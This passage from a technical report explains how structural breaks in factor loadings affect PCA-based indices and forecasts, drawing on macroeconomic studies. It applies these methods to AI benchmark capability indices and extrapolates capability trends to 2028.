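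They also looked at 132 monthly US economic series from 1960 to 2003, split at 1984. That year is a common starting date for the Great Moderation, a long period in which output and inflation fluctuated less. The criterion gave seven factors for the whole sample, four for the years before 1984 and six for the years after. A break in all the loadings could have produced as many as ten factors in the whole sample, so some factors probably carried over from the first period to the second.

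An analyst who only wants to separate what the series share from what is specific to each can keep the extra factors. Recovering the original factor requires fitting the periods separately or building the break into the model, as regime-switching factor models do. A capability index requires recovering the original factor, because its users want one number with the same meaning before and after the break.

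### When a break adds no factor

Suppose the new training method had doubled all four loadings, from 1 to 2. The loadings would still point in the same direction, so PCA would still find one factor. Nobody could tell this change from one in which the loadings stayed at 1 and the models' capabilities became twice as spread out, because the loadings and the factor affect the scores only through their product.

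PCA hides the ambiguity by fixing the factor's variance at one over the whole sample. Koo, Wong and Zhong (2024), in *Disentangling Structural Breaks in Factor Models for Macroeconomic Data*, point out that with this convention, a change in the factor's size has to appear as a change in the loadings, even if the loadings are stable. They separate the two by writing the new loadings as

Λ₂ = Λ₁Z + W

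Λ₁ and Λ₂ are the lists of old and new loadings. With one factor, Z is a single number that rescales all the old loadings together, and W is whatever the rescaling can't explain. The procedure has three steps:

1. Run PCA separately on the data before and after the break, which gives two sets of loadings.
2. Regress the new loadings on the old ones. The slope is Z, and it measures the change in the factor's size.
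3. Take the residuals of this regression as W, the change in the loadings themselves.

The new loadings equal the old loadings times Z, plus W. If all the loadings double, Z is 2 and W is zero. If they go from 1, 1, 1 and 1 to 2, 2, 0 and 0, Z is 1 and W is 1, 1, −1 and −1, so the whole change counts as a loading break. Only a nonzero W adds factors. In simulations with three true factors, Koo and colleagues found that the usual criterion still gave three factors when only the factors' variances and correlations changed, but about six when only the loadings changed.

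The method led to a very different interpretation of the Great Moderation, which earlier studies had treated as a break in loadings. Koo and colleagues used 124 quarterly series and estimated that the total variance of the factors fell by 65% to 75%, depending on how many factors they assumed. This fits the economic history, in which many series became less volatile at once. Loadings also changed in 51 to 72 of the series. At the 2008 recession, the total variance hardly changed, but about half the series again had loading breaks.

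However, the split into Z and W is partly a convention. Suppose the new method raises the loadings of two mathematics benchmarks from 1 to 2 and leaves those of two recall benchmarks at 1. The regression gives a Z of 1.5 and a W of 0.5, 0.5, −0.5 and −0.5. This means that the factor grew by half while recall became less responsive to it, although the simplest description is that recall did not change. An analyst can choose between these descriptions only with outside reasons to believe that the loadings of certain benchmarks stayed the same.

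The factor's variance is the spread of capability among the models in a group. This spread can change simply because an evaluator tests different models, such as only frontier models one year and many small ones as well the next. The resulting change in correlations does not mean that the benchmarks measure something different.

### How much instability PCA tolerates

Many economists use PCA on long samples despite these problems, with good theoretical grounds. Bates, Plagborg-Møller and colleagues (2012), in *Consistent Factor Estimation in Dynamic Factor Models with Structural Instability*, asked how much the loadings can change before PCA stops being consistent. PCA is consistent if its estimates approach the true factors, up to scale and rotation, as the numbers of series and time periods grow.

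PCA can tolerate changes in loadings because it averages over many series. Suppose 100 benchmarks have loadings of 1, and each loading then moves up or down by 0.5 at random. The average loading typically changes by only 0.05, so an equal-weight factor is almost unaffected. With 12 benchmarks, the average typically changes by 0.14, which is still tolerable.

Averaging over more benchmarks doesn't cancel out changes in loadings that go in the same direction. If half the loadings rise by 0.5 and the others stay the same, the average rises from 1 to 1.25, whether there are 12 benchmarks or 12,000. An equal-weight factor would then exaggerate differences between new models by 25% relative to differences between old ones.

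Bates and colleagues gave conditions under which PCA remains consistent for three kinds of change in the loadings. If every loading fluctuates independently around a fixed value, PCA remains consistent even when the fluctuations don't shrink as the dataset grows. If the loadings drift as independent random walks, PCA remains consistent as long as the total drift over the sample becomes small in larger datasets. If there is a single large break, PCA remains consistent even if the affected loadings all shift together, as long as the number of affected series grows no faster than the square root of the total number of series.

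The last condition is the relevant one for a new training method. It describes growth rates and doesn't give a limit for a particular dataset, but the square root of 144 is 12, or about 8% of the series, while the square root of 12 is about 3.5, or 29%, so the tolerable share is larger in a small battery. However, the protection also depends on averaging over a large number of unaffected series, which a small battery lacks.

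The simulations used a break about as large as the one in US data around 1984, where the mean squared change in loadings was 21% of the mean squared loading before the break. At this size, with 35 of 100 series affected, PCA recovered the factors nearly as well as it did without a break. The break in the four-benchmark example is much larger, at 100% by the same measure.

They then kept the affected share of series fixed as the dataset grew, and accuracy levelled off below the value it reached without breaks. A method like reasoning training might raise scores on mathematics, coding and science together, which is closer to this case than to independent drift. Collecting more benchmarks of the same kinds wouldn't solve the problem, because the same share of them would shift.

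These studies measure accuracy as an average over all time periods. In a simplified case with no noise, the average error grows with the square of the share of periods after the break, so a break that affects only the last tenth of the sample causes a twenty-fifth as much average error as one at the midpoint. This is reassuring for an economist studying sixty years of data, but less so for someone who wants to know how capable the newest models are, because the error is concentrated in those models.

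Estimates of the number of factors are more fragile. Bates and colleagues found that the usual criteria counted too many factors after a large break, with no sign that the error would disappear in larger samples. They argue that this often doesn't matter for forecasting, because a regression can use a few extra factors. They cite *Forecasting in Dynamic Factor Models Subject to Structural Instability*, in which Stock and Watson (2009) preferred factors from the whole US sample to factors from shorter periods, even though many loadings clearly changed around 1984. A forecast can still fail if there is a break in the equation that links the factor to its target.

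The robustness results and the extra-factor result are therefore compatible. With a large dataset and scattered changes in loadings, PCA can recover the general direction of progress and still report a misleading number of factors. A set of a dozen benchmarks, several of which respond to the same training method, is close to the worst case both for recovering that direction and for counting factors.

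### Testing for a change in loadings

The most direct test examines one benchmark at a time. Breitung and Eickmeier extract the factors from the whole sample and take each series' residuals. They regress these residuals on the factors and on a copy of the factors that is zero before the break. If the loadings are constant, the regression should explain almost nothing. The test statistic is the number of time periods multiplied by the regression's R². With one factor, a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With 50 models in place of time periods, an R² of 0.08 would be significant.

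Adding up these statistics gives a joint test for all the series. In simulations with 20 series and 50 time periods, the smallest dataset tried, the joint test gave a false alarm 5.2% of the time, close to the intended 5%. With 50 series, 100 periods and loadings that averaged 1, it detected a shift of 0.2 in the loadings in 69% of simulations and a shift of 0.25 in 88%. These detection rates are for a break at the midpoint, where it is easiest to detect.

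The joint test also assumes that residuals are independent. With 100 series and 100 periods, a correlation of just 0.2 between successive residuals raised the false-alarm rate to 66%. Breitung and Eickmeier correct for this by modelling how each series' residuals depend on their past values. AI models have no equivalent time ordering, so an analyst would have to group related models or keep only one per family.

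Another approach looks for breaks in a few estimated factors instead of in hundreds of loadings. Han and Inoue (2013), in *Tests for Parameter Instability in Dynamic Factor Models*, test whether all the loadings are constant by comparing the factors' variances and correlations before and after the break. This comparison would easily detect the break in the derivation above, where f and f* have a correlation of 1 among old models and −1 among new ones. Chen, Dolado and Gonzalo (2013), in *Detecting Big Structural Breaks in Large Factor Models*, look for a change in the regression of one estimated factor on the others.

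The drawback is that in simulations by Koo and colleagues, Han and Inoue's test rejected stability every time, whether the loadings had changed or only the factors' variances and correlations. Koo and colleagues' own pair of tests, one for Z and one for W, mostly distinguished these two cases. With 200 series and 200 to 500 periods, the W test detected loading breaks in 86% to 97% of simulations before correcting for multiple testing, and gave a false alarm in about 10% when only the factors had changed.

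But their joint W test is poorly suited to AI benchmarks. It averages W over all the series and checks whether the average differs from zero. The theory behind it assumes that positive and negative loadings roughly cancel out, whereas AI benchmarks nearly all load positively. When the old loadings are equal, the regression makes the W values sum to exactly zero, as 1, 1, −1 and −1 do, so the joint test would miss the break however large it was. Their tests for individual series don't have this problem.

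An analyst also has to decide how many factors to include. A break can make one factor look like two when the count is estimated from the whole sample. If the analyst includes both, the extra factor absorbs the break and the test doesn't detect it. Breitung and Eickmeier therefore recommend choosing the number of factors separately before and after the suspected break date.

The break date may be uncertain, and Breitung and Eickmeier extended their test to unknown dates in the 2011 journal version. The usual approach is to compute a test statistic for every candidate date and use the largest, with a stricter threshold to allow for the search. *Testing for multiple change-points in macroeconometrics* (Boldea and Hall, 2025) describes this approach for simpler regressions. Analysts typically exclude candidate dates in the first and last 15% of the sample, because a break there would leave too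 little data on one side. In a table of 96 models, the search would therefore miss any break that affected only the newest 14, which are the models people would most want to test.

Finally, saturation can also produce a significant result, even when no new training method has changed the models, because it pushes a benchmark's loading in a linear model towards zero. In the earlier example of easy, medium and hard benchmarks, a test that compared weak models with strong ones would find a break in the loadings even though a single capability explains every score. Analysts should therefore remove saturated benchmarks, or fit S-shaped curves, before testing for a break.

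### Reasoning models and the first component's falling share

The best-known claim of a loading break in AI comes from Krakauer, who divided model releases into four periods and ran a separate PCA on each. The four benchmarks were MMLU (general knowledge), GSM8K (school mathematics), MATH (competition mathematics) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). The first component's share of total variance fell from 92% in the second period to 64% in the fourth, when reasoning models arrived.

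Krakauer also ran a permutation check, a form of parallel analysis that uses 10,000 shuffles of the real scores instead of random numbers. The last column of the table gives the 95th percentile of the first component's share across these shuffles.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share | Share exceeded by chance 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% | – |
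| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% | 61% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% | 64% |
| September 2024 onwards | 4 | 0.43 | 64% | – |

The middle two periods pass the check easily, with no sign of a second factor in either. Each lasted about a year or less, so a long-run trend can't account for much of the correlation between benchmarks. The correlation is therefore good evidence that models of similar age shared a strong common factor.

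Krakauer did not apply the check to the fourth period, because four models are too few for four benchmarks. With seven models, the first component of unrelated benchmarks explains 64% or more of the variance one time in twenty, and with four models this happens more often. If the four models' scores were random and normally distributed, the first component would explain at least 50% of the variance on average. A first component of 64% in this period is therefore compatible with a strong factor, a weak one or none.

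The fourth period's second eigenvalue is probably weaker evidence for a second factor than Krakauer's reported value of 1.88 suggests. That analysis appears to scale its eigenvalues differently from the permutation check, making them larger by a factor of n/(n − 1) for n models. On the usual scale, the value is about 1.41, which is above the Kaiser rule's threshold of 1 but below the chance thresholds of about 1.5 for the periods with seven and eight models. Krakauer describes the second factor as suggestive and unconfirmed, which seems right.

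The permutation checks are also the wrong test for a loading break, because they test whether each period has a common factor, not whether the factor changed between periods. For a single pair of benchmarks whose correlation falls from 0.90 among eight models to 0.73 among seven, a standard test for a difference between two correlations gives a p-value of about 0.4. The fall in the average correlation over all six pairs is somewhat more informative, but the pairs come from the same few models.

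Reasoning models can't have caused the fall from 92% to 80%, because it happened before the first of them came out. This part of the decline is better supported than the later one, since it rests on more models. Krakauer attributes it to developers specialising and adopting different architectures, which is plausible.

A narrower range of capability could explain much of the decline without any change in loadings. If the noise also stayed the same, a fall in the standard deviation of capability to 29% of its earlier value would lower the average correlation from 0.90 to 0.43. The models in the second period differed a lot. On Krakauer's scale from 0 to 100, Llama 2 70B Chat scored 0 and GPT-4 scored 58. In the fourth period, o1-preview and DeepSeek R1 both scored 100. In Koo and colleagues' terms, the change may be mostly in Z.

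Krakauer also added models one at a time in order of release and repeated the PCA after each. The first component's share never fell below 90%, peaking at 95.5% in early 2024 and ending at 93.3%. A change-point test was significant (p = 0.004), but successive samples differ by only one model, and Krakauer cautions that the test does not separate a trend over time from a structural change. The test also places the change in early 2024, again before reasoning models.

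The direction of the first component provides more direct evidence about loadings. With the four benchmarks, no new model rotated it by more than 0.6 degrees. After Krakauer added GPQA Diamond, DeepSeek V3 rotated it by 6.4 degrees, the largest rotation in the analysis. Krakauer treats this as a change in what general intelligence means for these models. But two sets of weights 6.4 degrees apart still have a cosine similarity of 0.994, where 1 means identical, so they would rank most models in the same order. Dropping GPT-4 from the full sample of nineteen models rotates the component by 3.4 degrees, so a single model can noticeably affect its direction.

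Krakauer's evidence that gains in one skill come at the expense of another is weaker than it looks. Krakauer removed the first component from the five benchmarks and found that 7 of the 10 correlations between residuals were negative, with an average of −0.24. But when the component weights five benchmarks almost equally, each model's residuals must add up to nearly zero, so a high residual on one benchmark must be offset by low residuals on others. If the residuals have equal variances, their average correlation will be about −0.25 whether or not any trade-off exists.

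The residual correlation was 0.59 between MATH and GPQA Diamond and 0.53 between GSM8K and HumanEval, so hard reasoning separated somewhat from routine problem-solving. When Krakauer split the data by period, the correlation between MATH and GPQA Diamond fell from 0.92 in the second period to 0.13 in the third. Each of these estimates comes from seven models, so the fall may be partly luck.

These data therefore support a strong common factor in 2023 and 2024, but they do not show whether reasoning models changed the loadings. Such a change remains a reasonable hypothesis, and Epoch AI also separates reasoning from non-reasoning models when it estimates trends. To test it on one pair of benchmarks with 80% power, evaluators would need about 19 models in each period to detect a fall in correlation from 0.90 to 0.43, and about 56 to detect a fall to 0.73. The models in both groups would need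 a similar range of capability and scores on the same unsaturated benchmarks, so evaluators would have to run a few dozen older models on current tests.

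## Forecasting from an extracted factor

Economists forecast from factors with a factor-augmented regression, a forecasting equation that uses extracted factors as predictors. They estimate it in two steps:

1. Extract a few factors F_t from a large panel of series, usually with PCA.
2. Regress the target y, measured h periods later, on those factors and on a few other known predictors w_t, such as the target's own recent values.

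The equation is

y_{t+h} = a + b′F_t + c′w_t + ε_{t+h}

where a, b and c are coefficients and ε is the forecast error. Suppose it is January 1970 and an economist wants to forecast the growth of industrial production over the coming year. The economist pairs each past month's factors with growth over the following 12 months. The last usable month is January 1969, because later outcomes aren't known yet. The fitted equation then turns the factors for January 1970 into a forecast.

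### Two factors against 215 predictors

Stock and Watson, in *Macroeconomic Forecasting Using Diffusion Indexes* (2002), tested the method on 215 monthly US series from 1959 to 1998, covering output, jobs, housing, interest rates, prices and other areas. They forecast four measures of real activity and four of prices, 6, 12 and 24 months ahead. To imitate real-time forecasting, they started in January 1970 and used only the data up to that month to standardise the series, extract the factors and estimate the equation. They then moved forward one month at a time and repeated these steps. They used the revised figures available in 1999, so the exercise was somewhat easier than real forecasting.

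The simplest comparison method was an autoregression, which predicts a series from its own past values. A vector autoregression used past values of three related series, and a third method used well-known leading indicators. The factor forecasts also used the target's own recent values. The table gives each method's mean squared error 12 months ahead, divided by the autoregression's, so lower is better.

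| Method | Industrial production | Personal income | Manufacturing and trade sales | Employment | Consumer prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregression | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Vector autoregression | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 1.05 | 0.91 |
| Leading indicators | 0.86 | 0.97 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| One factor | 1.06 | 1.03 | 0.98 | 1.01 | 0.64 |
| Two factors | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
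| Four factors | 0.54 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.83 | 0.74 |

With two factors, the typical error for industrial production fell from 4.9 percentage points of growth to about 3.9. The standard errors are large (0.25 for the squared-error ratio of 0.63), so small differences between methods mean little. But the two-factor forecasts were also better at longer horizons. At 24 months, the leading indicators did worse than the autoregression on all four measures of real activity, while two factors still reduced the squared error by 12% to 35%. The leading indicators had an unfair advantage, because Stock and Watson had chosen them partly for their forecasting record over the same decades.

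A few factors can forecast better than many separate predictors because estimating each coefficient adds error. For the first 12-month forecast, a regression on all 215 series would have had only 109 observations, so infinitely many sets of coefficients would have fitted the past data perfectly. Estimation adds error even when there are fewer predictors than observations. With 100 independent observations and normally distributed predictors, estimating two coefficients raises the expected squared forecast error by about 3%, and estimating 50 roughly doubles it. Combining many series into a factor also averages out the noise in each one.

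Stock and Watson's *Forecasting Using Principal Components From a Large Number of Predictors* (2002) proves that forecasts from estimated factors approach those from the true factors as the numbers of series and periods grow. Small panels can support only a few factors. In simulations with 50 series and 25 periods, on a scale where 1 means identical to the forecasts from the true factors, the forecasts from estimated factors scored 0.90 when there were two true factors but only 0.65 when there were five.

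The row for one factor shows the risk of forecasting from a single index. The first factor, which mostly reflected output and employment, accounted for more variance than any other. Yet by itself it added almost nothing to forecasts of real activity, because each target's recent past already contained much of the same information. Adding the second factor, which reflected interest rate spreads, unemployment and unused industrial capacity, improved the forecasts. PCA ranks components by how much of the panel's variance they explain, and this ranking may not match how well they predict the target.

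One factor was enough to forecast inflation, but only when the forecast also used past inflation. Without past inflation, the one-factor forecast of consumer prices had a squared error 60% larger than the autoregression's.

### Where a forecast can fail after a jump

Suppose a forecaster uses a capability index to predict how many professional tasks the best AI model will complete a year from now. A sudden advance can spoil this forecast in three ways:

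- **The index mismeasures the new models.** Saturated benchmarks or a loading break might make a gain look half as large as it is. The forecast then starts from the wrong place.
- **The link between index and target changes.** Developers might start training heavily on professional tasks, so that models with the same index value complete more of them than before.
- **The index leaves its old path.** The current value and the link may both be right, but the index rises by 25 points next year when the forecaster expected 14.

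A factor-augmented regression can confuse the last two, because b depends on both the link between factor and target and how the factor itself moves over time. Suppose a factor keeps a fraction φ of its value from one quarter to the next, and the target has a loading of λ on it. The best coefficient for a forecast h quarters ahead is then λφ^h. With λ = 1 and h = 4, a drop in φ from 0.9 to 0.7 lowers the coefficient from 0.66 to 0.24, even though the link between factor and target has not changed.

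An analyst can distinguish the two by regressing the target on the factor's value in the same period. If that relation is stable but the forecasting coefficient has changed, the likely cause is a change in the factor's own dynamics.

AI forecasts are more vulnerable than most economic forecasts to a break from past patterns. Stock and Watson converted most of their series to changes or growth rates, so their factors fluctuated around a stable average and most new values fell within the range of past ones. A capability index keeps rising, so a forecaster has to extend both its trend and its relationship to the target beyond the range of the data.

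### What happened when economic relations broke

In 2009, Stock and Watson tested 144 quarterly series for a suspected break in 1984. Factor loadings changed significantly after the break for 41% of the series, but the coefficients on the factors in equations forecasting four quarters ahead changed significantly for 72%. This difference suggests that the factors' own dynamics changed too, though Stock and Watson considered this unconfirmed.

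They then compared three ways of handling the break. The first used the whole sample for both the factors and the forecasting coefficients. Keeping the whole-sample factors but estimating the coefficients separately for each period reduced the average squared error by 9% before 1984 and by 25% afterward. Estimating the factors separately as well made no real difference before 1984 and raised the error by 7% afterward. Shorter samples made the factors noisier, which outweighed the benefit of adapting them to each period.

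The 25% is probably too optimistic, because the comparison measures fit on the same data used to estimate the coefficients. With nine coefficients and about 90 quarters, separate estimation would reduce the error by roughly 5% even if nothing had changed, and by more when forecast periods overlap, as these did. *Forecasting in factor augmented regressions under structural change* notes that other research on breaks in these regressions was also in-sample.

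Applied to AI, this result would mean estimating capability from the full history of models, but its link to a target from recent ones. However, Stock and Watson kept four factors for the whole sample, though each half needed only three, so the extra factor could absorb changes in the loadings. The analogy is limited because a single capability index has no extra factor to do this.

Even when there is clear evidence of a break, adapting to it may not improve forecasts. *Evidence on Structural Instability in Macroeconomic Time Series Relations* (Stock and Watson, 1994) examined 5,700 relations between pairs of monthly series. Instability was widespread, but models with coefficients that changed over time had limited success in improving on simpler forecasts.

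The 2008 financial crisis looks mainly like a change in the factors' path. In *Disentangling the Channels of the 2007–09 Recession* (2012), Stock and Watson studied 200 series and concluded that the economy had received larger versions of familiar shocks and had responded in historically predictable ways. An economist who knew the factors' future path could therefore have predicted much of the movement in the series, but the old data did not reveal that path. Koo and colleagues found loading breaks in about half their series, which suggests that the relations between the factors and the series also changed somewhat. Both results can be right, since a change can be statistically significant and still too small to spoil a forecast.

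In 2020 the problem was the size of the movements. US unemployment rose from about 4% to nearly 15% in a single month. One month 20 standard deviations from the average would account for more than a third of a series' variance over 60 years, so a few such months can dominate both the factors and the coefficients. Michele Lenza and Giorgio Primiceri found that dropping the pandemic months could be acceptable for estimating coefficients but greatly understated the uncertainty of forecasts. Stock and Watson's 2002 procedure would also have removed the most extreme of these months, because it treated values very far from the median as missing. An analyst who cleaned AI scores this way might delete an important jump in performance.

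Morico and Stauskas (2025), in *Robust Tests for Factor-Augmented Regressions*, compared euro area forecasting equations with and without factors, using a dataset of 118 series. They report that the factors had substantial predictive power, especially around large breaks such as the pandemic. This is evidence that the factors improved the forecasts, but the forecasts could still have been poor.

### What the remedies cost

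Most remedies give recent data more weight, which reduces bias after a break but makes estimates noisier. The simplest case is forecasting a constant average. Suppose there are 50 past observations, the average shifted just before the last five, and the noise has a variance of 1. The table gives the expected squared error of the next forecast for shifts of different sizes, measured in standard deviations of the noise. A forecaster who knew the true average would have an expected squared error of 1.

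| Method | No shift | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all 50 observations | 1.02 | 1.83 | 4.26 |
| Average of the latest 10 | 1.10 | 1.35 | 2.10 |
| Average of the latest 5 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.20 |
| Weights that fall by 10% with each step back | 1.05 | 1.40 | 2.44 |
| Average of all 50, plus the latest error | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Midpoint of the 50- and 5-observation averages | 1.07 | 1.27 | 1.88 |

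Using only the five observations after the break works best if the shift is large, but adds 18 points of error if there was no shift. It improves the forecast only when the shift exceeds about 0.47 standard deviations. With one observation after the break, that threshold rises to about 1 standard deviation. Thresholds are also higher for forecasting equations with several coefficients, because they need more data than a single average does.

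Down-weighting old data removes the need to estimate when the break occurred. If the weights fall by 10% with each step back in time, the estimate is about as noisy as an average of 19 observations, and after five observations from after the break it reflects only about 41% of the shift.

Intercept correction adds the latest forecast error to the next forecast. It corrects for a lasting shift immediately, but it copies all the noise in the latest observation into the forecast. This is why the error in the table is 2.00 whatever the size of the shift. Averaging several recent errors reduces the noise. Intercept correction can't repair a trend break. If an index used to gain 10 points a year and now gains 15, correcting its current level still leaves a three-year forecast 15 points too low.

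Forecast combination, shown in the last row of the table, averages several forecasts. It is never the best method in the table, but it avoids the largest errors. It helps more when the forecasts' errors are less correlated. Averaging ten forecasts with equally large errors cuts the squared error by 90% if the errors are uncorrelated, but by only 18% if they correlate at 0.8.

Lee and Seregina (2023), in *Combining Forecasts under Structural Breaks Using Graphical LASSO*, found this kind of shared error in the European Central Bank's survey of professional forecasters, who tended to overestimate or underestimate growth together. They point out that equal weights are surprisingly hard to beat, partly for this reason. Unequal weights can do better in theory, but forecasters have to estimate them, and the estimation error can outweigh the gain. They beat equal weights in their data by separating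 shared errors from individual ones and letting the weights change between regimes. Their method handles breaks that have already happened but does not try to anticipate new ones.

Several AI forecasts that extend the same index would share nearly all their error after a jump. Averaging them with a forecast based on something else, such as planned spending on computing, should help more than averaging them with each other. None of these remedies protects the first forecast after a break, because there are no data yet from after the break to adapt to.

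### Observational scaling laws

Ruan and colleagues applied a similar two-step method to language models in 2024. Researchers usually find a scaling law by training models of increasing size and measuring how performance changes. Ruan and colleagues instead used public models that others had already trained, and called the result an observational scaling law. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect the models' scores on standard benchmarks and use PCA to reduce them to three components, which together account for about 97% of total variance.
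2. Within each family of models, such as Llama 2, relate the components to the logarithm of training compute, the amount of calculation used in training. The relation is close to a straight line, but some families gain more capability than others from the same compute.
3. Using the weaker models, regress the logit of the score on a target task on the components.
4. Use the fitted equation to predict how the stronger models will do on that task.

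The predictions worked well on several abilities that had seemed to emerge suddenly. The method also predicted the performance of models such as GPT-4 on agent tasks from simpler benchmarks and weaker models. Because the method works with logits, it can predict a steep rise in the raw score.

This is a forecast across models, not across time. Using it for a model that doesn't exist yet requires predicting that model's components from its training compute or from a trend. Training compute is a less reliable predictor for reasoning models, because they also use a lot of compute when they answer.

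Govind Pimpale and colleagues added time to the forecast in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025), testing six methods on 38 models. Some of these methods first predicted a principal component. The final forecasts instead used a model's release date to predict its Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, and then used that rating to predict agent scores. They forecast that the best agents would solve 87% of SWE-bench Verified by the start of 2026, and warned that this might be too low because their method ignored the extra compute that newer models spent on reasoning. The leading result by then was about 81%, from Claude Opus 4.5, so the forecast was close but slightly too high. However, a single benchmark near its ceiling is a weak test of a forecasting method.

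### From capability to time horizon

Ho and colleagues estimated a similar link between their capability scale and METR's time horizon, the human completion time of tasks that a model finishes with a given probability. They fitted the link on a random 60% of the models with time-horizon data and checked it on the rest:

time horizon in minutes = exp(3.69 C − 4.58)

Capability on the combined scale explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon. The logit of a model's GPQA Diamond score explained 75%, and the median across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 62%. Some individual benchmarks explained more than the combined scale, including FrontierMath at 97%, but with only about 10 models in common, a high figure can easily occur by chance.

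These results support using a combined index rather than a typical single benchmark. They are weaker evidence about forecasting future models, because a random split puts models of the same age in both groups. Fitting the relationship on older models and testing it on newer ones would be closer to a real forecast.

The exponential also magnifies errors in estimated capability. A difference of 0.1, less than the gap between o3 and GPT-5, changes the predicted time horizon by about 45%.

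### Extending the capability trend to 2028

Ho and colleagues' main forecast extends a straight line. They took the models that were the most capable at release and found that the frontier rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67). Three more years at this rate would add 1.65 units, and their projection reaches about 4.4 in October 2028, compared with 2.65 for GPT-5.

They translate this into a time horizon of 17 weeks, with an interval from 2.6 to 30 weeks. Their formula gives about 1,900 hours for a capability of 4.4, which is 11 weeks of work around the clock or 48 40-hour weeks. Readers can easily misjudge the forecast if they don't know which kind of week it uses. The forecast also extends the formula far beyond GPT-5, whose predicted time horizon is about three hours.

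The confidence interval for the growth rate assumes that a single trend continues. Ho and colleagues tested that assumption by extending the trend as it stood at the start of September 2024, just before the first reasoning models. The line slightly underpredicted the following year. Every model that advanced the frontier after the beginning of October was a reasoning model. They chose the date because it was close to the worst case, so the small error is fairly encouraging. But one test around one known break gives little evidence of how often such breaks occur or how large the next one will be.

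A shorter window would have made that forecast much worse. GPT-4 scored 1.60 in March 2023 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 1.81 in June 2024. A line through them rises by about 0.17 units a year and puts GPT-5 at 2.0 in August 2025, which is 0.65 too low. Giving recent data more weight would also have made the forecast worse, because recent progress had been slow.

The forecast target was the index itself, so measurement error or a changed relationship between the factor and the target can't explain the whole forecast error. Frontier capability departed from its previous trend, much as the economy's factors did in 2008, though a change in the factor loadings may account for part of the measured gain.

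Forecasters can try to anticipate changes in the rate of capability growth by modelling its causes. Ho and colleagues estimated that better algorithms would raise frontier capability by about 0.3 units a year if training compute stayed the same, and that capability rises by 0.168 units for each unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. The remaining 0.25 units of the 0.55-unit annual rise would then correspond to compute growing about 4.5-fold a year. If compute growth slowed to twofold a year, total progress would fall to about 0.41 units a year, and capability would rise by 1.2 units over three years instead of 1.65.

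This approach lets a forecaster include known plans for new data centres, but its inputs are very uncertain. The estimate for algorithms runs from 0.1 to 0.5 units a year, a wider range than the interval around the simple trend. The approach also wouldn't have predicted reasoning models, which were an algorithmic advance.

### Where the index stands now

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that Claude Fable 5.2 set an ECI record of 174 in November 2026, beating GPT-6 Astra's 169. The new score is higher than the trend for reasoning models before Astra would have predicted.

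Comparing this with the 2025 forecast requires a rough conversion, because Ho and colleagues used different units. On the ECI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 20 points apart by definition. On the earlier scale, they were 0.84 or 0.68 units apart, depending on the version of Sonnet. A rate of 0.55 units a year is therefore about 13 to 16 ECI points a year. Starting from GPT-5's score of 150 in August 2025, that rate gives a forecast of about 167 to 170 for November 2026.

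Fable 5.2 is 4 to 7 points above that, or three to seven months ahead of schedule. Epoch AI's switch to Bayesian scoring probably explains little of the difference, since it moved the scores of models stronger than GPT-4 by only about a point on average. Some of the difference may be noise, because a record is the highest of several uncertain estimates and so tends to be slightly too high. Bogaart and colleagues also caution that the score is a single data point.

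By the same conversion, the forecast for October 2028 corresponds to an ECI of about 192 to 201. To reach it from 174, the frontier would need to gain 9 to 14 points a year. Epoch AI has measured a gain of 14 points a year since September 2024, so the forecast can come true even if progress slows somewhat.

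## Nonlinear and multi-dimensional alternatives to one linear factor

A factor-augmented regression contains two linear relationships, one between the factor and each series and one between the factor and the forecast target. Economists have tried replacing either or both with curves, and some let the factor's behaviour switch between regimes. In the two most detailed comparisons below, the best nonlinear methods cut forecast errors by about a tenth at a one-year horizon and by almost nothing at the shortest horizon. AI researchers, by contrast, have mostly given each AI model several capability scores instead of one.

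### Squared components

In 2008, Jushan Bai and Serena Ng proposed one of the simplest changes. The analyst adds the square of every standardised series to the table and runs ordinary PCA on the result. In other versions, the analyst runs PCA on the squares alone, or extracts linear factors and adds the squares of those factors to the forecasting equation.

Squaring magnifies large movements. A value 0.1 standard deviations from the average becomes 0.01, while one three standard deviations away becomes 9. Hauzenberger, Huber and Klieber (2023) point out in *Real-time inflation forecasting using non-linear dimension reduction techniques* that the squares therefore add little information in calm periods and much more in a recession.

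Squared terms can represent a period when many series move sharply, but they lose the direction of the movement, because a rise and a fall of three standard deviations both become 9. In a table of AI scores, the weakest old model and the strongest new one could have identical squared scores, and only the linear terms would distinguish them.

### Sufficient forecasting

Fan, Xue and Yao (2015), in *Sufficient Forecasting Using Factor Models*, keep the linear factors but let the target depend on them in any way:

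y_{t+1} = h(φ₁′f_t, …, φ_L′f_t, ε_{t+1})

Here f_t is the list of factors, each φ is a set of weights that combines them into one predictive index, ε is the error, and h is an unknown function. The method has five steps:

1. Extract the factors with PCA.
2. Sort the time periods by the value that the target took one period later, and divide them into equal groups.
3. Average each factor within each group.
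4. Find the combinations of factors whose averages differ most between groups. These are the predictive indices.
5. Fit a flexible curve or surface that relates the indices to the target.

The method can represent a threshold, such as a target that barely changes with a factor until the factor passes a certain level, but it can't correct errors in how the factor measures a jump.

Sufficient forecasting also needs a lot of data. In one simulation, the target depended on the product of two combinations of factors. With 500 predictors and 500 time periods, the method explained 72% of the variance in new data, compared with 27% for a linear regression on all the factors. With 100 periods, the figures were 22% and 17%.

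Fan and colleagues also forecast 13 quarterly US series, using seven factors from 107 other series. With two indices, their method beat the linear regression for 12 of the 13, but the median gain was only three percentage points of explained variance. The largest gains were for interest rates and stock prices, where the linear forecasts had done worse than predicting the average. Fan and colleagues chose many of the 13 because the first half of the data suggested that a second index would help, so the typical gain is probably smaller.

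### Kernel PCA

Kernel PCA replaces the straight lines between the factors and the series. It starts with a kernel, a function that measures how similar two rows of the table are. A common choice is the Gaussian kernel:

k(x_i, x_j) = exp(−γ‖x_i − x_j‖²)

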